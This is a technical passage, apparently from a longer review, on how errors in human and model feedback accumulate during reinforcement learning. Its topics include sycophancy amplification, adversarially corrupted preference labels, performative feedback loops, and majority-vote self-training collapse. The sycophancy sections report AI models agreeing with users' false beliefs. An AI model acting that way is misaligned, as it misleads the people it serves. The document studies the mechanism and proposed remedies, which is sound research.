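Take $B$ arrows of typical length $L$, and let $c$ be the average alignment between pairs of them, which is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. The squared length of their sum contains $B$ terms that pair an arrow with itself and $B(B-1)$ terms that pair it with another, so

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B L^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,c\big)$$

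If $c$ is zero, the sum has length $L\sqrt{B}$, so quadrupling the number of arrows only doubles its length. If $c$ is above zero, the pair terms dominate once $B$ is well above $1/c$, and the length grows in proportion to $B$. The factor in brackets is the same one that made a large crowd of similar raters equivalent to a handful of independent ones.

Correct contributions usually have some alignment, because different prompts call for overlapping skills. Call their alignment $c_g$, and call that of the errors' perpendicular parts $c_e$. Applying the formula to both sums gives the misdirection ratio that Wilson and colleagues derive:

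$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,k^2\;\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,c_e}{1 + (B-1)\,c_g}$$

Here $k$ is the typical length of an error relative to that of a correct contribution. The table shows $R$ for illustrative values, with one aggregate in five wrong, $k = 1$ and $c_g = 0.02$.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors ($c_e = 0$) | Errors with a common direction ($c_e = 0.08$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
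| 256 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

Both columns have the same error rate. A larger batch removes the misdirection in the first column but barely reduces it in the second, where $R$ approaches $\varepsilon k \sqrt{c_e/c_g}$. A developer can lower that limit only by having fewer wrong labels or making the errors less alike.

A "shared error" can also be one that recurs across items. Raters who all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia share an error on one item, but the resulting push on the parameters has little in common with the push from a wrong boiling point on a chemistry question, so such errors mostly cancel across a large batch. A preference for long answers may decide only the close comparisons, but it pushes the parameters in the same direction each time it does.

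Majority votes can produce errors that are scattered enough to be harmless. Wilson and colleagues found that when a model votes on its own answers to mathematics problems, the errors are about as scattered as random rewards. They also found that wrong labels chosen by response length can turn an update against the correct direction. Human raters' errors may be less scattered than the model's, because some of the raters' preferences apply to every prompt.

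### From one update to many

Train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on the actual aggregates and one on reference answers. To a first approximation, the gap between their parameters after $T$ updates is the learning rate $\eta$ times the sum of the $T$ errors. Split each error into a part of length $b$ that is the same every time, and a random part with mean zero and mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The random parts of different updates have no tendency to align, so their cross terms average to zero, and

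$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\text{gap}^2\big] = \eta^2\left(T^2 b^2 + T\sigma^2\right)$$

The shared part of the gap grows in proportion to $T$ and the random part in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose $b = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$, so that the shared part is far too small to notice in a single update. In units of $\eta$, the shared part is 5 after 100 updates and the random part is 10. Both are 20 after 400 updates, and after 10,000 the shared part is 500 and the random part is 100. At one update every two hours, close to the pace Jain reported for Cursor Tab, the two parts would be equal after about a month.

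Real errors can fall between the two cases. In a run with majority-vote labels, Wilson and colleagues found that the accumulated error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$. Reversing the sign of each update's error at random lowered the exponent to 0.54, so the errors had a small common part. The measurements covered only nine updates, too few to show what happens over hundreds.

Both growth laws assume that nothing pulls the parameters back. Correct labels often do, because the further a parameter strays from its best value, the more strongly they push against it. Let $x$ be that distance for one parameter, and let $h$ be the strength of the push per unit of distance. The model stops drifting where the two pushes balance, at

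$$h\,x = b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = b/h$$

Random errors make $x$ fluctuate around this point with a typical spread of about $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2h)}$, so cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the spread. But $b/h$ doesn't depend on the learning rate, so at a lower rate a shared error still moves the model to the same wrong point, only more slowly.

### How a small reward gap becomes a large change in behaviour

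The pull towards a reference model is a second restraint. For one prompt, the developer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Adding a little probability to response $y$ changes the total at a rate of $r(y) - \tau\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \tau$. At the best policy this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

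$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows where it is heading. If one kind of response scores $\Delta$ higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$.

Suppose users often state a mistaken belief, and the model agrees with them 30% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\tau = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise from $3/7$ by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, to about 3.2, so the model now agrees 76% of the time.

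The effect of further training depends on the reference model. If the developer keeps the original one, the best policy still agrees 76% of the time, so more training on the same reward does not raise agreement. If the developer resets the reference to the new model before a second round, the formula applies again from the new starting point. The odds rise by another factor of 7.4, and agreement reaches about 96%. A third round brings it to 99.4%. In general, $n$ rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as a single round with $\tau/n$, so each reset weakens the restraint from the original reference.

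Resets matter most for behaviour that starts out rare. If agreement starts at 1%, one round with the same reward gap raises it to only 7%, which a developer might accept. A second round raises it to 36% and a third to 80%, even if the raters' habits never change.

### Sycophancy and the learned reward

Excessive agreement of this kind is called sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula to work out when training increases it. They treat the reference model as fixed. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $A$ under the new policy is the average of $A\,e^{r/\tau}$ under the reference policy, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average leaves

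$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\tau}\right)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when, among the responses that the reference model would give, endorsing the false belief goes along with a high exponential weight. Let $p$ be the reference model's rate of agreement, and let $W_1$ and $W_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. The change is then

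$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(W_1 - W_0)}{Z}$$

In the example above, $p = 0.3$, $W_1 = 7.39$, $W_0 = 1$ and $Z = 2.92$, so $p$ rises by 0.46, from 30% to 76%. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that almost always corrects the user will change little in one round.

When the pull towards the reference is strong (large $\tau$), the weight $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$, and the direction of drift depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. With a weaker pull, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.2, and the tenth is charming and scores 0.6. The mean gap is −0.12, so the reward seems to favour honesty. At $\tau = 1$, agreement falls from 30% to 28%. At $\tau = 0.1$, it rises to 95%, nearly all of it from the charming responses, so a developer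 who tested the reward only by comparing averages would get the direction wrong.

#### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula can describe the raters' choices and the developer has unlimited data, the gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, averaged over all pairings of an agreeing response with a correcting one. If the fit is imperfect, the raters' bias still determines the gap's sign, as long as the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs.

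Counting votes can give a different answer from averaging log-odds. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The agreeing response gets 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the tenth pairing's log-odds are so strongly negative.

The bias is a preference for whatever the user already believes. Balancing the topics doesn't remove it, because a dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of an argument can still teach the model to agree with each of them.

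Raters may reward agreement with a user's mistaken belief because it seems kind, or because they share the belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when users rate responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The conjecture applies directly to products that learn from their users' ratings, since those users are always rating replies to their own prompts.

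#### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \tau\log\frac{W_1}{W_0}\right)$$

In the first example this is 0.2, which equals the reward gap. In the example with a few charming responses it is 0.37, even though the mean gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the penalised one is closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced. By that measure, it keeps as much as possible of whatever else the policy would have learned from the reward.

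The remedy needs information that ordinary feedback lacks. The developer has to know which prompts contain false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would also teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to endorse false beliefs too subtly for the detector to catch. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement steady. Even a perfect penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before training will still do so afterward.

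The paper does not test the penalty. It cites Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the corrected reward to choose among sampled responses.

#### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification computationally. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

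They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap, had a language model produce several responses to each, and kept the response that scored highest. As the number of responses per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version before that training.

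These results support the predicted direction of drift. They are weaker evidence that human raters cause it, because the tests started from finished reward models and didn't measure the raters' bias behind them. The main test also selected among responses without changing any parameters. Most prompts had a gap in favour of correction, so whether a real product became more sycophantic on balance would depend on the share of users who state false beliefs and the size of the gap on each prompt.

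### The running cost of wrong labels

Theorists also study how much a learner loses while it learns. The *regret* after $K$ rounds is the total shortfall compared with using the best policy from the start. With honest but noisy feedback, good algorithms have regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an adversary who sees each honest label and may flip up to $C$ of them. Each round, a rater compares the learner's latest behaviour with a fixed example. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the regret of their algorithm is at most of the order of

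$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{C}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. The parameter $\alpha$ sets which outcomes count, with $\alpha = 1$ giving the ordinary average and $\alpha = 0.1$ the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10, because a false label can do the most damage when it concerns the rare bad outcomes that the objective emphasises.

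If 1% of the labels are false over a million rounds, the first term for the ordinary average is 1,000 and the second is 10,000, leaving out $d/\kappa$. Per round, the first term keeps falling as $1/\sqrt{K}$, while the second stays at 0.01 as long as the adversary keeps falsifying labels at the same rate.

That is only an upper limit on the loss, but Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. They measure error by $\omega$, a limit on the total amount, over all rounds, by which each rater's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal rater's. With $m$ raters in each round, every algorithm has regret at least of order $\max\{\sqrt{K/m}, \omega\}$ in some situation.

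An example with two options explains the second term. Suppose ideal raters would prefer the better option to a standard response 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but the actual raters split evenly on both. Their labels don't show which option is better, so a learner who can't rule out either possibility will choose wrongly half the time on average and lose 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Having more raters helps with the first term only, since they all split evenly.

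A constant rate of wrong labels does not always cause this much loss. If the labels in the same example flipped at random 20% of the time, the better option would still win 56% of its comparisons and the other 50%, and a learner with enough comparisons could tell them apart. The total deviation $\omega$ and the number of false labels $C$ would still grow with every round spent on the better option. Both quantities measure only the amount of error, so the guarantees have to allow for its worst possible arrangement. They show that a constant fraction of wrong labels can cause a lasting loss, though the $1-2\varepsilon$ result shows that it sometimes doesn't.

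With ordinary pooling, a limited error can also cause more regret than it has to. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm averages all the labels, treats them as unbiased and explores the options that might turn out best. Its regret is at least of the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of $K$. With $\omega = 10$ and $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, this rate gives 1,000, while the best achievable rate for one rater gives about 110. The algorithm's margins of error cover chance variation but not bias, so they can exclude the true values, and the algorithm keeps choosing options that only look promising.

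Both papers reduce this damage by giving less weight to comparisons the learner is still very uncertain about. A label has the most influence where there is little other evidence, so a false one does the most harm there. Ni and Lai set each weight before the label arrives, so the label can't affect its own weight. In their experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted algorithm had lower regret than the same algorithm without weights.

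The guarantees assume that the developer can set a limit on the errors in advance, $C$ for one method and $\omega$ for the other. If the errors exceed that limit, the guarantee may fail. Without reference answers for at least some items, a developer has little basis for choosing the limit. Both methods also require a known formula for turning reward differences into choices. Ni and Lai further assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

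### Methods that discount suspicious labels

A developer can also try to find the wrong labels while fitting the reward model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R³M. It gives each comparison $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$, so that the chance of the rater's actual choice becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_c) - r(y_r) + \delta_i)}}$$

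A large $\delta_i$ explains a surprising choice as a mistake, without any change to the reward. To stop the method from explaining everything this way, each correction carries a cost of $\lambda|\delta_i|$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The best correction for a given reward model is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - \big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big),\; 0\right\}$$

In ordinary fitting, a comparison pushes on the score gap with a strength of 1 minus the predicted chance of the rater's choice. Substituting the best correction shows that R³M caps this strength at $\lambda$. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a 10% chance, the strength would be 0.9 in ordinary fitting and 0.2 in R³M with $\lambda = 0.2$.

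The method suits mistakes that are rare and inconsistent with the rest of the data. Bukharin and colleagues prove that its average squared error is at most a constant times $(s_0 + D)/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s_0$ is the number of wrong ones and $D$ is the number of prompt–response combinations. The proof assumes a finite list of combinations and limits on the size of rewards and corrections. The error approaches zero as $n$ grows if $s_0$ grows more slowly than $n$, but the bound levels off above zero if a fixed share of labels, such as 5%, is wrong.

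When most raters make the same mistake, the cap strengthens it. Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons of the same two responses favour the worse one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives that response a lead of 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.2$, R³M treats the 30 correct choices as outliers and caps their influence, which increases the lead to about 2.4. The reward model then predicts that 91% of raters will prefer the worse response. The same thing happens when the 30 raters have different tastes rather than being mistaken.

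Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots with artificial labels. In the harshest condition, they flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons, where one behaviour was much better than the other. The table gives performance as a percentage of that achieved by training with the true reward, first for ordinary fitting and then for R³M. The flip rates in the last two rows follow from the paper's formula.

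| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94 / 90 | 88 / 92 | 19 / 29 |
| 12.5% | 84 / 87 | 75 / 82 | 15 / 19 |
| 25% | 9 / 21 | 21 / 26 | 8 / 16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, though results varied so much between the ten training runs that several of the differences are uncertain. Neither method produced a useful robot when 25% of the comparisons were flipped. Random flips at that rate would halve the expected step and keep its direction, but the flips in this experiment always hit the most informative comparisons, so they removed far more of the signal.

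The researchers also applied R³M to Meta's Llama-2 7B language model, using existing human comparisons of dialogues and summaries. They combined it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's dialogue responses to the starting model's 64% of the time with R³M and 60% without it. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. R³M treated 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons as outliers, and Claude agreed with the human label less often on those than on the rest. The comparisons had no reference answers, so some of the outliers may have been honest minority preferences.

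## Theory: when the feedback depends on the model's own behaviour

The calculations so far assumed that raters make the same kinds of mistakes however the model changes. In a deployed product, the model can influence its own feedback. It determines what raters see, so nobody can reward an answer that the model no longer gives. It can also change what raters believe. For example, users who have read the same confident error many times may start to judge answers by it. Finally, it can change who stays to give feedback. If people who dislike long replies stop using the product, the remaining ratings will favour length.

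### A loop with one number

Let a single number $\theta$ describe how warm a chatbot's tone is. Left to themselves, users would ask for a warmth of $\mu$. The aggregate adds a constant error $b$, perhaps because quick ratings overvalue friendliness. For every unit of warmth that users have got used to, they ask for $s$ more. If the developer sets the model to whatever users last asked for, then

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \mu + b + s\,\theta$$

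A stable point is a value that this rule leaves unchanged. Setting $\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta$ gives $\theta = (\mu + b)/(1-s)$, so the error eventually shifts the result by $b/(1-s)$. Each round multiplies the existing error by $s$ and adds $b$, so the total builds up as $b + sb + s^2b + \dots$ The table shows this total in multiples of $b$.

| Sensitivity $s$ | After 1 round | After 5 | After 20 | Eventually |
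|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.1 | 57 | no limit |

A negative $s$ means that users tire of warmth and ask for less of it, which makes the error smaller. Above $s = 1$ the values grow without limit, and below $s = -1$ they swing back and forth by growing amounts.

Strong feedback also makes the error slow to appear. At $s = 0.9$, a developer who watched the first five rounds would see less than half of the eventual effect. Smaller updates slow the error further but, as before, don't change the end point. If each update moves the model a tenth of the way to what users asked for, then at the same $s$ it takes about 69 updates to halve the remaining distance to the end point.

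Even with $b = 0$, the loop ends at $\mu/(1-s)$ instead of $\mu$. This is an error if the users' new taste deserves less weight than their old one, but the mathematics can't determine whether it does.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this kind of loop to models with many parameters. Their standard example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They study a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, collects the data that result, and fits the next model to those data. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

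- The loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data, is *strongly convex*. On any fixed dataset there is a single best model, and the pull towards it grows by at least $h$ for each unit of distance.
- The loss is *smooth*. Moving the parameters or a data point by one unit changes the pull by at most $L$.
- The data have limited *sensitivity*. Moving the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most $s$. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)

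If two models are a distance $D$ apart, the data they produce differ by at most $sD$, which changes the pull on the next model by at most $LsD$. Since the pull grows by at least $h$ per unit of distance, the two retrained models are at most $(sL/h)\,D$ apart. If $s < h/L$, each round brings any two models closer, so retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. In the warmth example with a squared-error loss, $h = L$, so the condition is $s < 1$.

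Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose all users ask for detail when fewer than half of the replies are detailed, and for brevity otherwise. A developer who does exactly what they ask will switch between 100% and 0% detailed replies forever. No stable point exists, because the users' response jumps at one half. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, because the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its parameters.

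### Stable, best and correct

A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would fit those same data. But a different model might produce data that it fits even better. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces.

Their example is a forecast of an event whose probability rises with the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts a probability of $0.5 + \theta$, and the event happens with probability $0.5 + \mu + s\theta$. Retraining gives the earlier loop with $b = 0$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, the stable value is $\mu/(1-s) = 0.25$, where the model forecasts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The performatively optimal value is $\mu/(1-2s)$, or about 0.33, where the model forecasts 83% but the event happens 77% of the time. This forecast is less accurate as a probability,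 but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the event's probability is further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these two routes to a low loss *learning* and *steering*. A chatbot's ratings, for example, can improve through learning, because its answers get better, or through steering, because its users come to like the answers it already gives. Under the theorem's assumptions, the stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z s/h$ apart, where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, so steering can make little difference when the feedback is weak.

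Neither model has to be correct. In training on human feedback, the loss measures agreement with the aggregate, so an error in the aggregate affects both. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. A developer who gathers new feedback, retrains and gets the same model back has confirmed only that the model is stable. At $s = 0.9$ the warm chatbot would pass this test with an error of $10b$. Detecting the error requires reference answers from people the model hasn't influenced.

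### Strong feedback

What happens when $s$ is above the limit? Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large values, which changes the loop to

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \frac{\mu + b + s\,\theta}{1+\delta}$$

It now converges to $(\mu+b)/(1+\delta-s)$ whenever $|s| < 1 + \delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. When $\theta$ has many components and the same $s$ applies to all of them, the penalty changes their overall size but preserves their proportions, and a system that only ranks items needs only the proportions. Hardt concludes that if clicks on a platform depend 90% on an item's displayed rank and 10% on its quality, suitably controlled retraining will eventually rank by quality.

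Hardt's *stable signal* is the part of the feedback that doesn't depend on the model. If the raters make a constant error $b$, the stable signal includes $b$ as well as $\mu$, so retraining would converge to the direction of $\mu + b$ instead of $\mu$.

Errors can also grow relative to the correct signal if feedback depends more strongly on the model's behaviour for some qualities than for others. Suppose users correctly reward accuracy with a strength of 1, regardless of how the model behaves. They also mistakenly reward flattery with a strength of 0.2, and they become accustomed to it with $s = 0.9$. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula for this case gives final values of 1 for accuracy and 2 for flattery. With $\delta = 0.5$, the values are 0.67 and 0.33. The penalty puts accuracy back above flattery, but flattery still has about half the weight of accuracy, compared with a fifth in the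 original ratings.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback before the loop settles. If three successive models have values of 0, 1 and 1.9, the second change is 0.9 times the first. If there is no penalty, this means that $s = 0.9$ and the values are converging to 10. The method requires $s$ and the stable signal to stay constant, and it recovers only the sum $\mu + b$.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, are less optimistic about penalties, noting that they can eliminate the meaningful stable points along with the instability. They also prove that once $sL/h$ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even for a squared-error loss and data that shift linearly with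 the parameters, as long as the parameters are restricted to fixed limits.

A developer can avoid this obstacle by choosing at random among several models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that a random mixture of all the models such a method has produced becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have fitted the mixture's data noticeably better. The proof doesn't restrict how people respond to the models.

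For the users who switch between asking for detail and asking for brevity, retraining only on their latest requests never settles. Retraining on all requests so far averages the two, so the share of detailed replies approaches one half and then moves slightly above and below it. A mixture of these models is stable, although no single model is.

However, a stable model can still be stuck at an extreme. Suppose the chatbot's warmth is limited to between −10 and 10, with $\mu + b = 1$ and $s = 2$. At a warmth of 10, users ask for 21. The nearest allowed value is 10, so the model is stable at the maximum.

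The first method may need many deployments, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated departure from stability. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. With 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, the new method needs about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. It is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, unless the developer adjusts only a few of them. When $sL/h$ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model.

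### A model that learns from its own majority

The feedback depends most heavily on the model when the model supplies the votes itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the developer rewards whichever one the model gives more often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives the resulting update from the exponential formula in the previous section. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and a pull of strength $\tau$ towards the current model, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 2$, this adds 0.5 to its log-odds. With so many votes that chance plays no part, the probability of the right answer changes as follows:

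| Updates | Starting at 45% | Starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The model stays at 0%, 50% or 100% if it starts there, but any small departure from 50% grows. Two questions that start only 10 percentage points apart end up at opposite extremes, because the loop contains no outside signal like $\mu$. This happens only if the developer resets the reference model each round. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference model, exact optimisation stops changing the model after the first update.

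Developers usually take one gradient step per round, which covers only part of this distance. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that the model still converges on its initial majority answer if every step helps and the majority never changes. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that the model converges on the answer that was most likely at the start when each update is fully optimised and uses the average reward over all possible samples.

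Average accuracy can rise even as the model learns to answer many questions wrong every time. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer 55% of the time on each of 60 questions and 45% of the time on each of 40 others, for an average accuracy of 51%. Accuracy eventually rises to 100% on the first group and falls to zero on the second, which brings the average to 60%. A developer who tracked only the average would see steady improvement.

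#### The role of chance

With few votes, the model's less likely answer can win the majority by chance. If the right answer has a 45% probability and the model casts five votes, the right answer wins about 41% of the time. With update steps of 0.5 in log-odds, one such win raises its probability to 57%, which makes the next win more likely. Across all possible sequences of votes, the model has about a 34% chance of ending up with the right answer. By symmetry, if the right answer starts at 55%, the model has about a 34% chance of ending up with the wrong one.

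Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive a general formula for small steps. If two answers are close at the start and their log-odds differ by $g$, the runner-up wins with probability

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\left(Y > \frac{g}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one of their simulated examples, with eight votes per round, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, quartering the step size would lower this to about 15%, because smaller steps average over more votes before the lead becomes decisive. The outcome is usually settled long before the model looks certain.

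Hwang and colleagues tested an extended version of this theory on multiple-choice questions with three language models. Their predictions of the winning answers, fixed before training, were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterward. They continued training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached 95%, and the models did not switch to another answer on any of them.

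#### What changes with human voters

People can bring outside information, but less of it if they copy the model. Suppose each rater copies an answer sampled from the model with probability $w$, and otherwise answers independently and is right 60% of the time. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected share of right votes is

$$0.6\,(1-w) + w\,p$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $p = 45\%$, this is 52.5%, so a large vote corrects the model. With $p = 30\%$ it is 45%, so the vote strengthens the model's mistake. If fewer than one rater in six copies the model, the majority in a large vote will be right even when the model is always wrong. These figures assume that the independent answers don't share errors. Results from models voting on their own answers, where $w$ is in effect 1, may therefore exaggerate the danger for products with well-informed users.

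### When questions share parameters

The two-answer calculation treats each question in isolation. In a real model, an update on one question also changes the answers to other questions, which can help or harm.

Wilson and colleagues found evidence that training on majority votes can correct wrong majorities. Of 134 difficult mathematics problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of those had a right one by step 20. This correction rate was about three times the rate at which the majority differed between two independent halves of the samples, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. A calculation that treats each problem in isolation and assumes unlimited votes would predict no corrections.

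*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how sharing a parameter across questions can do harm. Each of $N$ questions has its own parameter, and one shared parameter, such as a general preference for option B, moves all the answers in the same direction. If half of the questions initially lean towards each option, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel, apart from a small accidental imbalance.

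While most questions are undecided, that imbalance reinforces itself. A slight shift towards B makes B win more votes, and those votes shift the shared parameter further. With three votes per question, this happens while the answers have probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Meanwhile, each question is settling on its own answer, and once it has settled, the shared parameter has more difficulty changing that answer. Each question-specific parameter learns from only one question, so questions settle more slowly when the training set is larger. The shared parameter learns from all the questions, so its speed doesn't depend on $N$.

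The shared preference wins the race when the number of questions exceeds roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/a)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^\star/F(p)\right]}, \qquad F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $a$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, $p$ is the initial probability of each question's leading answer, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. With $a = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical number is about 340 questions if the leading answers start at 55%, and about 3,400 if they start at 70%. Above the critical number, every question ends with the same answer, even though some started with the right majority.

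This mechanism may explain the collapse that experiments have recorded on large training sets. Ding tested it on a small neural network, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions made from the network's initial state underestimated the risk, because the connections between questions changed during training.

### Adding data from outside the loop

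A developer can weaken any of these loops with data that the model hasn't influenced. In the warmth example, let a share $f$ of each round's data come from an outside source with the correct value $\mu$. The error's final effect becomes

$$\frac{(1-f)\,b}{1-(1-f)\,s}$$

provided that $(1-f)\,s$ is between −1 and 1. If $s = 1.1$, the loop runs away without outside data. With 10% outside data it converges, but the error is $90b$. With 50% it is about $1.1b$. Enough data to stop a runaway loop may still be far too little to keep the error small.

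Hardt analyses a similar loop for language models, where each version trains on a mixture of fresh text and text from the previous version. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fresh data by $1-f$, where $f$ is the fraction of fresh text. With 10% fresh text, the gap halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds the same mixture each round, the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, so each halving requires the total number of rounds to grow about 1,000-fold. These formulas assume unlimited data, perfect fitting and no selection among the model's outputs.

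#### When people choose what the model learns from

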